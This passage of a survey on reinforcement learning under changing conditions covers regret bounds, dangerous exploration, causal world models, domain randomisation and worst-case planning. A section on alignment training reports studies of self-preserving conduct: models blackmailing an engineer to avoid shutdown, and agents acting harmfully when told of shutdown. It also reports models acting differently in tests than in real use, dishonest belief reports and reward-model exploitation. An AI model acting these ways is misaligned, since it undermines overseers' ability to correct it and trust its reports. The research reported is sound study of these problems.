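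Adding a new action is much easier to handle, because the time to update an approximate solution depends on h and the required accuracy, and hardly at all on the number of states. A new action can raise a state's value but never lower it. The algorithm passes on a change in value only once it is large enough to matter, and no value can exceed h, so each state passes on only a limited number of changes. A lander that gains an extra thruster is an example, whereas a weakened thruster changes what existing actions do and so belongs to the hard case. Even when actions are only added, keeping the solution almost exact is hard under the same hypothesis.

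Papadimitriou and Peng conclude that restarting may be better than updating, which fits the success of restarts in the regret proofs. They caution that a worst-case result never settles a question in deep learning. Their theorem covers agents that treat every state separately, and they leave open the case of agents that generalise from one state to others, as neural networks do.

### The case for learning in deployment

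Despite these drawbacks, Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed agents should never stop learning. Their argument covers *measurable deployment*, in which the agent still receives a trustworthy reward signal and can't realistically find a policy that is optimal everywhere. This excludes a program that has completely solved checkers, because its policy is already optimal, and a household robot that nobody scores, because it receives no reward signal. But a coding assistant can record which suggestions programmers accept, and a ride-hailing service can record which rides take place, and freezing their policies wastes that information.

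Cursor Tab collects data from users and releases an updated model every one and a half to two hours. Behdin and colleagues report that it made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted 28% more of those it made. Lyft's system let drivers complete millions more rides a year and added over $30 million in annual revenue. In a simulated test where friction slowly built up in a pendulum's joint, a frozen policy eventually failed, while an agent that kept learning maintained its performance.

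One objection is that companies already retrain their models periodically. Behdin and colleagues accept this as a form of continual learning, but they would like the agent to decide when to update instead of waiting for engineers to notice a decline. The regret bounds support only part of this position. In a changing environment, a policy that never updates can keep losing reward at the same rate indefinitely. But algorithms that restart on a schedule come close to the best possible rate, so the theory gives no general reason to prefer constant updating to well-timed retraining. Cursor's system is itself a series of fixed models, each used briefly.

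Another objection is that engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before they release it. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy also becomes unsafe as conditions change. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves. Lyft tested its system by switching back and forth between the old and new policies before the full launch. This answer is reasonable for code suggestions and ride matching, where a poor decision does little harm and the system can try again on the next request, but it is less convincing where a single mistake can do permanent harm.

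### When a mistake is permanent

All of the regret guarantees above assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. A bandit agent that picks a bad action loses one step's reward, and an agent whose task consists of short episodes loses at most the reward from the rest of the episode. For tasks without episodes, the bound includes the longest time the agent might need to get from one state to another, which is infinite if some mistakes are permanent.

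Plaut illustrates the problem with an environment called "Heaven or Hell". The agent starts with two actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to a state that gives 0 forever. Nothing indicates which is which, and the agent can't go back. Over T steps, an agent that picks the first action with probability q loses (1 − q) × T on average if that action leads to Heaven, and q × T if it leads to Hell. One of these is always at least T/2, so the worst-case loss averages at least 0.5 per step however long the agent runs, even though the environment never changes and B is zero.

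A designer might settle for a weaker guarantee, *asymptotic optimality*, which means that the agent eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. Every agent meets this standard in Heaven or Hell, because all policies are equally bad in Hell. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) shows that an agent can be asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, as long as the agent doesn't become more and more far-sighted over time. The paper's agent explores more when it expects to learn more, and its rate of exploration falls towards zero, but it never stops exploring for good.

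A year later, the same researchers proved that any agent with this guarantee must try everything, which would make it dangerous (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*). More precisely, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, the agent will follow, infinitely often, every plan a computer could carry out.

To see why, suppose the agent tries a plan ten times and never again. Now imagine a second environment that is identical except that the eleventh attempt brings the highest possible reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both, so it would never make the eleventh attempt in the second environment either, and would miss the permanent reward. That would violate its guarantee, which covers the second environment too, so the agent must make the eleventh attempt. The same reasoning applies to every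 later attempt.

An agent can't keep attempting a plan and survive indefinitely if each attempt has at least a small chance of destroying it. With a risk of 1 in 1,000, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. The theorem covers any event, including harm to other people. With probability 1, either the event happens or the agent loses the ability to cause it. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost this ability "incapacitated", because an agent that can do much in the real world can usually destroy itself. They grant that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which is capable at chess but has no means of destroying itself.

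The theorem assumes that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance. It also assumes that no course of action in the real environment yields nearly the highest possible reward forever, since an agent that found one would have no reason to keep exploring. The result concerns an unlimited run, so it gives no limit on how long the disaster could take to happen.

The first assumption is the easiest for a designer to avoid. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he never found out, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to try. An agent that starts with reasonable beliefs and weighs the risks may also decide to stop exploring.

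Cohen and colleagues give an example with two buttons. The safe one always pays 0.5. The risky one has a 50% chance of never paying; otherwise, it pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With the probabilities and discount rate they use, a plan that tries the risky button at the first step is worth about 0.59 per step, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent sensibly gives up. It will then miss the reward if the button starts to pay at step 200, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

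A changing environment worsens this conflict. In a stable one, an agent can drop an action after seeing it fail often enough. If the action might improve later, the agent has to keep checking it, as in Zhang's example, where it checked about 1,000 times in a million steps. If each check had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, the agent would have a 63% chance of being destroyed during the run. Many proofs in reinforcement learning avoid the issue by assuming that the agent can always get back to any state. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption is worse than most simplifications because an algorithm that relies on it may fail catastrophically in the real world, not just slightly. They and Plaut instead give the agent a mentor who can take over in risky situations.

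### Worst cases and typical cases

Each of these lower bounds has the form "for every algorithm, there is an environment in which it does at least this badly", so none of them describes what happens in every environment. The hard environments are carefully designed so that the gaps between actions are just small enough for noise to hide, the changes follow no pattern, and earlier experience never helps.

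The same amount of change can also cause almost no loss. Suppose two actions give rewards of exactly 0 and 1, and the rewards swap 1,000 times during a million steps. The variation budget B is 1,000, for which the worst-case loss was about 10%. But an agent given the two possible rewards in advance can switch actions whenever it receives a 0, so it loses only one point per swap, or 0.1% in total. If all rewards rise and fall together, B can be large although the best action never changes, and the agent loses nothing by ignoring the changes. The loss can also be small when conditions recur, if the agent keeps what it has learned about each.

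The budget is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent will lose in a particular deployment. The loss also depends on how visible the changes are and how much of the agent's knowledge still holds after them, and designers have to measure both.

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, partly with William Macready, concern averages instead of worst cases. Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions in each of ten situations, and training has shown it the right choice in eight. The right choices in the other two can combine in four ways. If all four are equally likely, every rule gets one of the two right on average, whether it follows the pattern of the first eight, reverses it or tosses a coin. More generally, the theorems show that when every possible problem is equally likely, no learning method does better on average than any other on cases outside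 its training data.

Data alone cannot settle the choice, as with the vase in Plaut's coffee example, so the agent also needs some assumption about how new situations resemble old ones. But the theorems don't show that learning fails in practice, because they treat every possibility as equally likely, and a world like that would have no regularities. Unlike the regret bounds, they also don't specify how much an agent will lose. A limited variation budget is an assumption about regularity, since it means that the near future mostly resembles the recent past. Under that assumption, some methods are provably better than others. An agent that restarts at suitable intervals is guaranteed an average loss that approaches zero when B grows more slowly than T, while an agent that never discards old data may keep losing at a constant rate.

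## What an agent must know to cope with new conditions

The regret bounds for changing environments apply to agents that must learn from fresh experience after every change. An agent could avoid much of this regret if it already knew enough about its environment to work out what a change would do. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of shifts must have learned what causes what in its environment. Knowing correlations is not enough, because the same correlations can fit several causal explanations.

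### Two explanations of the same records

Suppose a program decides whether each patient on a hospital ward should get an anti-inflammatory drug. The drug is worth 10 points to a patient with a certain inflammation, and its side effects subtract 4 points for every patient who takes it. Lab results arrive too late to guide treatment, but they appear in the program's training data. Of every 100 past patients, 40 had both the inflammation and an infection, 40 had neither, 10 had only the infection and 10 had only the inflammation.

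Half the patients had the inflammation, so the drug was worth 10 × 0.5 − 4 = 1 point on average, and the program learns to give it. In the records, 80% of infected patients also had the inflammation, compared with only 20% of the others. The infection may cause the inflammation, or inflamed tissue may be easier to infect, and both explanations fit the records exactly.

Now the hospital starts giving every patient an antibiotic that prevents the infection. This is an *intervention*, an outside change that sets a variable regardless of its usual causes.

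| | If the infection causes the inflammation | If the inflammation causes the infection |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the inflammation before the antibiotic | 50% | 50% |
| Average value of the drug before | +1 point | +1 point |
| Patients with the inflammation after the antibiotic | 20% | 50% |
| Average value of the drug after | −2 points | +1 point |

The program should stop giving the drug in one case and continue in the other. To choose correctly, it needs P(inflammation | do(no infection)), the probability of the inflammation when something prevents the infection. The records give only P(inflammation | no infection), which is 20% under both explanations because it describes patients who happened not to get infected.

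A *causal model* contains the missing information. It consists of a graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. An intervention replaces the probabilities for one variable and leaves the others unchanged, so anyone with the model can calculate its effect.

### What Richens and Everitt prove

Their theorems concern an agent that observes some of the variables in its environment, makes a single decision, and earns a reward that depends on the decision and the environment. The shifts are *local interventions*, which change a variable by a rule that ignores all other variables, such as fixing its value or adding a constant to it. The agent must also cope with the loss of any of its observations and with every mixture of these interventions, in which each happens with some probability.

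If an agent chooses optimally under all these shifts, its choices determine the complete causal model of everything that influences its reward, including variables it never observes. If its regret is small but not zero, its choices determine an approximate model. For small regret, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, anyone with an approximate causal model can calculate a policy for each shift, and the regret of these policies grows in proportion to the model's errors.

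The result covers "almost all" environments, but not some finely balanced ones. For example, one variable might affect how widely another varies but not its average. If the reward depends only on the average, the agent's choices will never reveal the link. The result also requires that the best decision depend on the environment. If a drug helped everybody, a program could give it under every shift without knowing anything about infections.

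### Finding the point where the choice flips

The proof describes how an investigator could recover the model from the agent's choices. The investigator knows the reward function and can ask what the agent would do under any shift, but doesn't know the environment's probabilities.

Suppose the infection does cause the inflammation and the program is optimal. The investigator describes a ward where a share q of the patients got the antibiotic and the rest all have the inflammation. The drug is worth 6 points to each patient in the second group. Let v be its unknown average value in the first group. On the whole ward, the drug's average value is

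q × v + (1 − q) × 6

The program gives the drug when q is small but not when q is close to 1. As the investigator raises q, the choice flips at 0.75. The average value must be zero at that point, so v is −2. Since v = 10p − 4, where p is the share of antibiotic patients with the inflammation, p must be 20%.

The investigator then repeats the procedure for patients who all have the infection, and finds that 80% of them would have the inflammation. The infection therefore affects the inflammation. If the inflammation caused the infection instead, both figures would have been 50%. For larger environments, Richens and Everitt start with the variables that affect the reward directly, then work back through their causes one at a time.

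An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. If the program can lose up to 0.3 points per patient, its choice might switch anywhere between q = 0.71 and q = 0.79. The investigator could then conclude only that p is between 16% and 24%.

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They simulated imperfect agents by calculating the best decision and choosing at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. Even when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected reward between the two decisions, the procedure found the correct causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

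The simulation shows that the procedure tolerates fairly large errors. The researchers calculated the agents' decisions from the true environment instead of training the agents, so the simulation does not show that trained agents learn causal models. The environments were also about as small as they could be.

### How far the theorems reach

The agent in the theorems is told which shift has occurred. This restriction doesn't weaken the conclusion that a causal model is necessary, because an agent that copes without being told could also cope if it were told, by ignoring the message. The theorems therefore apply to it too.

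A causal model is enough for low regret only if the agent also knows what has changed. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that answers questions about the weather from a station's readings. When the station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", a capable program that is told about the fault ignores the gauge and estimates the wind from the other readings. If it isn't told, it first has to detect and diagnose the fault, and a perfect model of the weather may not be enough for that.

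The theorems also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward. This is true of a program that classifies images, but not of the lander or nearly every other robot. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such agents, and Ceriscioli and Mohan proved that it does in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025). Their example is an industrial robot that moves around a plant, uses tools and transforms products. They also studied tasks with several agents and with sequences of decisions in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025).

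The most restrictive assumption is that the agent must cope with every possible intervention on every variable in its environment, which no real agent has to do. If the antibiotic were the only change the hospital program ever faced, the program would need only one yes-or-no fact, whether more than 40% of patients would still have the inflammation, which is far less than a causal model. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts still have some causal knowledge, but their theorems don't establish how much.

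Some shifts fall outside the set. A new kind of variable may appear, like the vase in Plaut's coffee example. There may also be a change in which cases reach the agent, as when a hospital starts to admit only its sickest patients.

### When more data does not help

A learning method calculates its policy from its data. If a method could guarantee low regret under all the shifts in the theorem, an investigator could recover the causal model from its policies, which would mean the data contained enough information to identify the model. No method can offer that guarantee when the data can't identify the causal model.

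In the hospital example, we can calculate the loss this limit causes. Suppose the program gives the drug with probability g after the antibiotic arrives. On average, it loses 2g points per patient if the infection causes the inflammation, and 1 − g points if the inflammation causes the infection. The worst-case loss is smallest at g = 1/3, where the program loses two thirds of a point per patient either way. A million more records from before the antibiotic would make the estimates of the original percentages more precise but would not reduce this loss.

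This limit concerns what can be guaranteed. A method may still do well by luck if its inductive biases happen to favour the right explanation, just as the maze agent's happened to favour colour over shape.

Other information can settle the question. The hospital could give the antibiotic to randomly chosen patients and compare how often they and the other patients develop the inflammation. Some data from the new conditions may also be enough, even if it doesn't include the right decisions. If inflammations become rarer after a change known to act only on infections, infections must cause inflammations.

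Assumptions can also help establish the direction of cause and effect. If the designers know that the infection always comes first, they can rule out the reverse explanation. For measurements on a continuous scale, researchers can sometimes infer the direction from passive records alone, for example by assuming that the effect is a nonlinear function of the cause plus independent noise. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred direction may be wrong too.

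An agent trained by reinforcement learning has an advantage here because its actions are interventions, but they show only the effects of what the agent controls. The hospital program could learn what the drug does by withholding it at random, but this would not show what the antibiotic does to the inflammation.

An agent that learns only from recordings of others lacks even this advantage. Imagine recordings of a human pilot who fires the main engine whenever the craft falls too fast. If the recordings omit the craft's speed, firing the engine will appear to go with hard landings. In *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, Yu (2026) examines robot controllers that first predict a future outcome and then infer an action to go with it. Yu proves that every such controller behaves identically to some policy that maps observations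 directly to actions. Predicting an outcome is therefore not enough for a controller to learn what its actions cause. Using a model to choose a better policy requires knowing those effects, which recordings may not reveal.

### From new environments to new goals

Agents may also face new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related theorem about an agent that observes the whole state of an environment with finitely many states and can reach any state from any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

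The agent's choices then determine an estimate of the environment's dynamics. The error in each transition probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent does at least 90% as well as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of up to 100 steps and 0.0075 for goals of up to 10,000. Longer goals can make up for poor performance. If an agent does only 10% as well as the best possible agent on goals of up to 1,000 steps, the error is still at most 0.071.

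The proof again relies on finding the point where the agent's choice flips. Suppose a robot's gripper works on 70% of attempts. An investigator asks the robot to make 100 attempts and lets it choose between two goals, having at most r attempts succeed or having more than r succeed. Its first action commits it to one goal. As r rises, a perfect agent switches from the second goal to the first at r = 70, which reveals how reliable the gripper is.

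The theorem has an exception for agents that look only one step ahead. Such an agent just needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state immediately. It makes the same choice whether two actions succeed 90% and 20% of the time or 30% and 10%, so we can't infer bounds on any single probability from its choices.

Richens and colleagues tested the idea on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every length, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. Even so, as the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error of the extracted model fell at about the rate the formula predicts.

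Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that uneven performance of this kind is unavoidable. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and considers only its current state and goal, no single success guarantee can cover goals of every length. They therefore test one transition at a time. With P = 0.5, goals of up to 100 steps and δ = 5%, their error bound is 0.019, compared with 0.073 from the original theorem, but the original is tighter beyond about 3,000 steps. The agent's behaviour isn't enough to determine how the environment works outside the tested transitions. Their main procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent in a known environment but can't discover the dynamics of an unknown one.

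*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracted models from agents that control a simulated arm, using the agents' learned estimates of how much reward each action would bring. Agents that earned more reward had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. The researchers varied the size of the agents' networks, so larger networks may have improved both reward and accuracy without one causing the other.

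The theorem about goals assumes that the transition probabilities never change, so it applies less to shifts than its title may suggest. After a shift, the model in the agent's policy still describes the old environment. Richens and colleagues also point out that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. An agent could correctly predict next week's infections and inflammations for every action it might take, and so pursue any goal well, without having the information to tell which causes the other within the week, but it would need to know this when the antibiotic arrived.

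### Containing a model and reasoning with one

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A large table that listed the right first action for every goal would meet the theorem's conditions. An investigator could work out the gripper's reliability from the table, although looking up an action in it involves no reasoning.

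If the gripper's reliability falls to 50%, an agent that plans with an explicit model can change one number and recalculate. In the table, many entries are now wrong, and nothing links them. This may partly explain why, in the NS-Gym tests, being told of a change helped a planner far more than it helped a fixed network.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state. The extended theorem applies even to an agent that sees nothing and does very little reasoning. Such an agent only has to do the arithmetic needed to choose its first action. It can then pursue the goals in the proof optimally by moving at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually reach every state.

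Cifuentes adds that this agent needs to know the environment's probabilities only because its goals refer to the true state. If its goals referred to its observations instead, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, since moving at random would no longer be optimal.

Similar claims have been too strong before. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem that people often summarise as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that the regulator follows a fixed rule, which may assign the same action to every state. By that standard, a controller that always forces a switch off would count as a model of the switch. The newer theorems avoid this problem because they recover actual probabilities.

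Evidence that an agent uses a model has to come from examining the agent's internals. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment by Li and colleagues on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in training.

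Asking an agent what it believes is less reliable. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee that an agent reports its beliefs honestly, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead learn to give answers its evaluators would judge true. These answers can match honest ones throughout training but differ later, on questions the evaluators can't check.

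## Training for varied conditions, the worst case, or a good enough result

When designers can't tell which conditions an agent will meet, they can train it to do best on average across many conditions, to do best in the worst of them, or to do well enough in all of them. These aims can favour different policies even when the designers have the same information.

### Randomising the simulator

*Domain randomisation* changes the simulator between training runs. For the lander, a designer might draw the gravity, engine thrust and wind at random before each landing. In the form that Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe, the agent then looks for the policy with the highest average reward over N versions of the environment:

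J_avg(π) = (1/N) × [ J₁(π) + J₂(π) + … + J_N(π) ]

The designer hopes that the real environment will resemble some of the versions used in training. In 2017, researchers showed that varying the appearance of simulated scenes could produce policies that worked on real images without training on any. Others soon varied physical properties in the same way to train robots that walk or handle objects.

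One policy for many conditions is usually a compromise. Suppose a craft needs a sideways push of 1 unit, and its engine delivers either 0.5 or 1.5 units for every unit the agent commands, with equal probability. An agent that assumes a normal engine, which delivers exactly what is commanded, commands 1 unit and is off by half a unit either way. The command with the smallest average squared error is 0.8, which cuts that error from 0.25 to 0.20. But if the engine is normal, the craft gets only 80% of the push it needs. If the engine might deliver 0.1 or 1.9 units instead, the best command falls to about 0.55, and a craft with a normal engine gets only about 55% of the push it needs.

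An agent with memory can avoid much of this compromise by inferring the current conditions from the results of its recent actions. If it commands 1 unit and the craft gets 0.5, it can command 2 units next time. An agent that has practised with both normal and crossed wires can fire one engine briefly, see which way the craft turns, and use the right commands for the rest of the landing. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and the agent adapts because training taught it a rule for responding to different histories. OpenAI's robot hand, which solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019, combined a network with memory and a simulator that automatically widened its range of conditions as the policy improved.

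This approach also has drawbacks. The agent spends its first few actions finding out which conditions it is in, which is dangerous if one wrong burn can crash the craft. It also learns to tell apart only the conditions it has practised. An agent trained with engines of varying strength may treat a delayed engine as a weak one and fire it for longer, which makes the craft overshoot.

### How wide to make the range

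One approach is to train the agent on a range of conditions wide enough to cover every one it might meet. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested this by training policies without randomisation and with four increasingly wide ranges, using three learning methods on 18 simulated control tasks. The narrowest range varied the mass of a robot's parts by up to 15% either way, and the widest varied it from half to 1.8 times its normal value. Friction, damping, motor strength and limb length also varied.

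The researchers then tested the policies, without further training, in 15 environments close to normal and 15 more distant ones, where mass differed from normal by 15% to 30%. The two widest training ranges covered all the distant test conditions but did not consistently produce better results there than the narrower ranges. When a simulated finger had to spin an object, policies trained on the narrowest range did well in the distant environments, even though all of these environments lay outside that range. In the environments close to normal, training on a narrow range often produced better results than training without randomisation, but widening the range could reduce the gain.

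Hamed and colleagues explain that a wider range of conditions makes the task harder to learn and leaves less practice for each one. They tested only in simulation and used the best of several training runs, so an ordinary run may do worse.

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove an upper limit on how much a shift can add to an agent's losses. For an episode of H steps, the added loss is at most

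H × L × W_start + H² × L × (K + 1) × W_dynamics

The two W terms measure how much the starting states and the dynamics differ between training and deployment. Each is the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. L and K measure how sharply rewards and later states respond to such differences. Because of the H² factor, the same change in dynamics can do up to 100 times as much harm in an episode ten times as long. Randomisation should help if it brings the training conditions closer to those in deployment, which it did for Qian and colleagues in two small grid tasks. By the same reasoning, a range that extends far beyond the real conditions could worsen performance.

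Domain randomisation also requires a simulator that designers can alter freely, but some designers have only a score from the environments where the agent will work. Usaratniwart and colleagues imagine an agent that looks for weaknesses in a client's computer network. The client lets the developers see how well the agent did but not what happened inside the network. Their method trains the agent in a few environments that the developers can fully access. It repeatedly adjusts the reward there, keeping the adjustments that raise the agent's score in the environments they can't see into. On simulated robots, it did about as well as domain randomisation that had full access to both groups of environments.

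### The best method depends on the deployment

Hamed and colleagues compared three learning methods and found that none consistently benefited most from randomisation. The best method also depended on whether simulated experience or time was scarce. PPO needed more simulated experience than the other two, but often produced a good policy sooner because it ran 2,048 simulators at once.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, argue that such reversals are unavoidable when an agent continues to learn from a pretrained starting point. They separately tested three choices: whether to start from the earlier policy, keep penalising optimistic estimates of reward, and keep the old data. Each choice improved results on one task and worsened them on another.

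Researchers report a similar pattern in language models. During reinforcement learning, developers often penalise a model for straying too far from its original behaviour. When a program can check the answers, removing this penalty can improve the model's reasoning. But when the reward comes from a second model that imitates people's preferences, the penalty is essential, because without it the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

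Ma and colleagues conclude that designers should measure how well earlier training fits each deployment instead of looking for one method that works best everywhere. Their paired examples prove that none of these choices is always right, but don't show how often the usual choice fails. A designer who has no data from the deployment also can't make the measurement they recommend.

### How far alignment training carries over

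Developers of language models face the same problem in *alignment training*, which is meant to make a model behave as they intend. They can't train the model on every situation in which it might do harm. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training data for older Claude models. The test used fictional dilemmas in which the model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down.

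Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, in all of which the assistant resisted the temptation, reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

In another set of examples, users described their own ethical problems and the model gave careful advice, but faced no dilemma itself. With 3 million tokens of this data, the model did as well on the test as it had with 85 million tokens of test-like data, and it did better on a broader automated audit of its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that direct training on test-like dilemmas had not improved results on separate audits. They warn that such training is risky because the test no longer detects a problem that largely remains elsewhere.

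The success of the advice data depended on the last step of preparing it, not on its distance from the test. In that step, a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no such training. Variety also helped, though less. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to simple chat exercises, the model improved faster on the dilemmas, even though the tools were of no use in the exercises.

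A December 2026 update from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues show that some data carries over much better than other data, while Lindsey describes what often happens in practice. The earlier experiments also used mainly small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests miss.

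What a model learns from examples also depends on the documents it was trained on beforehand. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on the same examples of which cheeses to prefer. Before that, they trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by pro-American values, and the other on documents that explained them by affordability. The first copy went on to favour pro-American positions on policy, and the second to prefer accessible products in areas such as art and fashion. The examples fitted more than one rule, as they did for the agent that went to the yellow star instead of the red gem, but here the researchers could influence which rule the model learned.

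In tests where an agent learns that it will soon be shut down, the same method reduced the rate of harmful behaviour from 54% to 7% for one model and from 68% to 5% for another, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. A rival method reduced the rates to 14% and 48%. The researchers studied only one kind of misbehaviour and did not check whether the effect lasts through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement from their own documents about the constitution did last through a further round of reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

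All these results depend on tests, and a test is another environment that may differ from deployment. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), how well such measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations is a central question that remains open. In one of the company's studies, some models often reasoned about what a test was meant to measure, and these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even where they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

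### Optimising for the worst case

An average can hide a disaster that happens rarely. *Worst-case optimisation* chooses the policy whose result in the least favourable environment is best:

π* = the policy π with the highest value of min over e in U of J_e(π)

U is the *uncertainty set*, the set of environments the designer wants to allow for. The designer has to specify which environments to include, but not how likely each one is.

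When an environment has a manageable number of states, designers can compute this policy efficiently if the uncertainty about each action in each state is separate from the rest. The calculation works backwards, one step at a time:

V(s) = max over a of { min over p in U(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′) V(s′) ] }

Here U(s, a) contains the possible probability distributions over the next state. If the designer has an upper and a lower limit for each probability, the program can easily find the minimum by assigning as much probability as the limits allow to the next states with the lowest values.

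Real uncertainties are often linked. For example, gravity has one unknown value that affects every state, so the worst value at one step may not be the worst at another. The general problem with linked uncertainties is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. Designers who train neural networks usually look for bad conditions by trial and error, and they can't be sure they have found the worst ones.

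Ignoring the links makes the calculation easy again but adds environments that can't exist. Suppose one of a lander's two side engines may be weak, and each burn of a weak engine loses 1 point. A policy that fires each engine five times loses at most 5 points. Treating every burn separately allows whichever engine is firing to be the weak one, so the calculated worst-case loss is 10 points. This may rule out a good policy because of a fault that could never happen.

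The choice of set matters even when the calculation is exact. In the table, policy A performs best in normal conditions, B copes with an expected kind of shift, and C keeps the craft on the ground.

| Policy | Normal conditions | After the shift | Severe storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −50 | −50 |
| B | 7 | 5 | −5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the set contains only normal conditions and the shift, the worst results are −50 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C, so the designer chooses B. To compare this with the choice by average, let p be the probability that a run takes place after the shift:

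average for A = 10 − 60p

average for B = 7 − 2p

A has the higher average only if p is below 3/58, or about 5.2%. If p is 1%, A averages 9.4 and B about 7, so a designer who chooses B for its better worst case gives up about 2.4 points a run on average. If p is 10%, A averages 4 and B averages 6.8, so the designer would choose B by either method.

Adding the storm to the set changes the choice to C, which keeps the craft on the ground, because B would lose 5 points in a storm and C would lose nothing. The designer gives up 7 points on every normal run to avoid losing 5 points in a storm, even if storms happen only once in a million runs. A set that is too wide can therefore produce an agent that avoids losses but does nothing useful.

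One remedy is to minimise the largest regret instead. B's regret is 3 points in normal conditions, 0 after the shift and 5 in the storm. C's largest regret is 10, because it earns nothing in normal conditions, and A's is 55. The designer would therefore choose B with or without the storm. Another remedy is to set a range for the probability of the shift and plan for the worst value in it. If the range is 0 to 4%, A averages at least 7.6 points and B at most 7, so the designer can choose A. If the range extends to 8%, A might average only 5.2, and B is the safer choice.

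Planning without probabilities is easiest to justify when they are hard to estimate and the possible loss is large. About 57 independent runs without a shift would show, with 95% confidence, that p, the probability of a shift, is below 5.2%. If A lost 5,000 points in a shift instead of 50, A would have the higher average only if p were below 0.06%, and the designer would need about 5,000 runs without a shift to establish that. p would also have to stay constant across the runs.

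Control engineers face the same choice. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that treat model errors as disturbances of limited size from methods that assign them probabilities. The first kind can guarantee that a system always stays within its limits, and the second can guarantee that it does so with a stated probability. Both guarantees depend on describing the errors correctly. Standard reinforcement learning without a model of the dynamics provides no such guarantee by itself.

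### Settling for good enough

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon proposed a different method, which he called *satisficing*, for decision-makers with limited information and computing power. A satisficer sets a standard, looks at options one after another and accepts the first that meets it. Someone selling a house, for example, might take the first offer above a fixed price instead of trying to work out the highest price any buyer would pay. The satisficer can raise the standard if good options turn up quickly, or lower it if none do.

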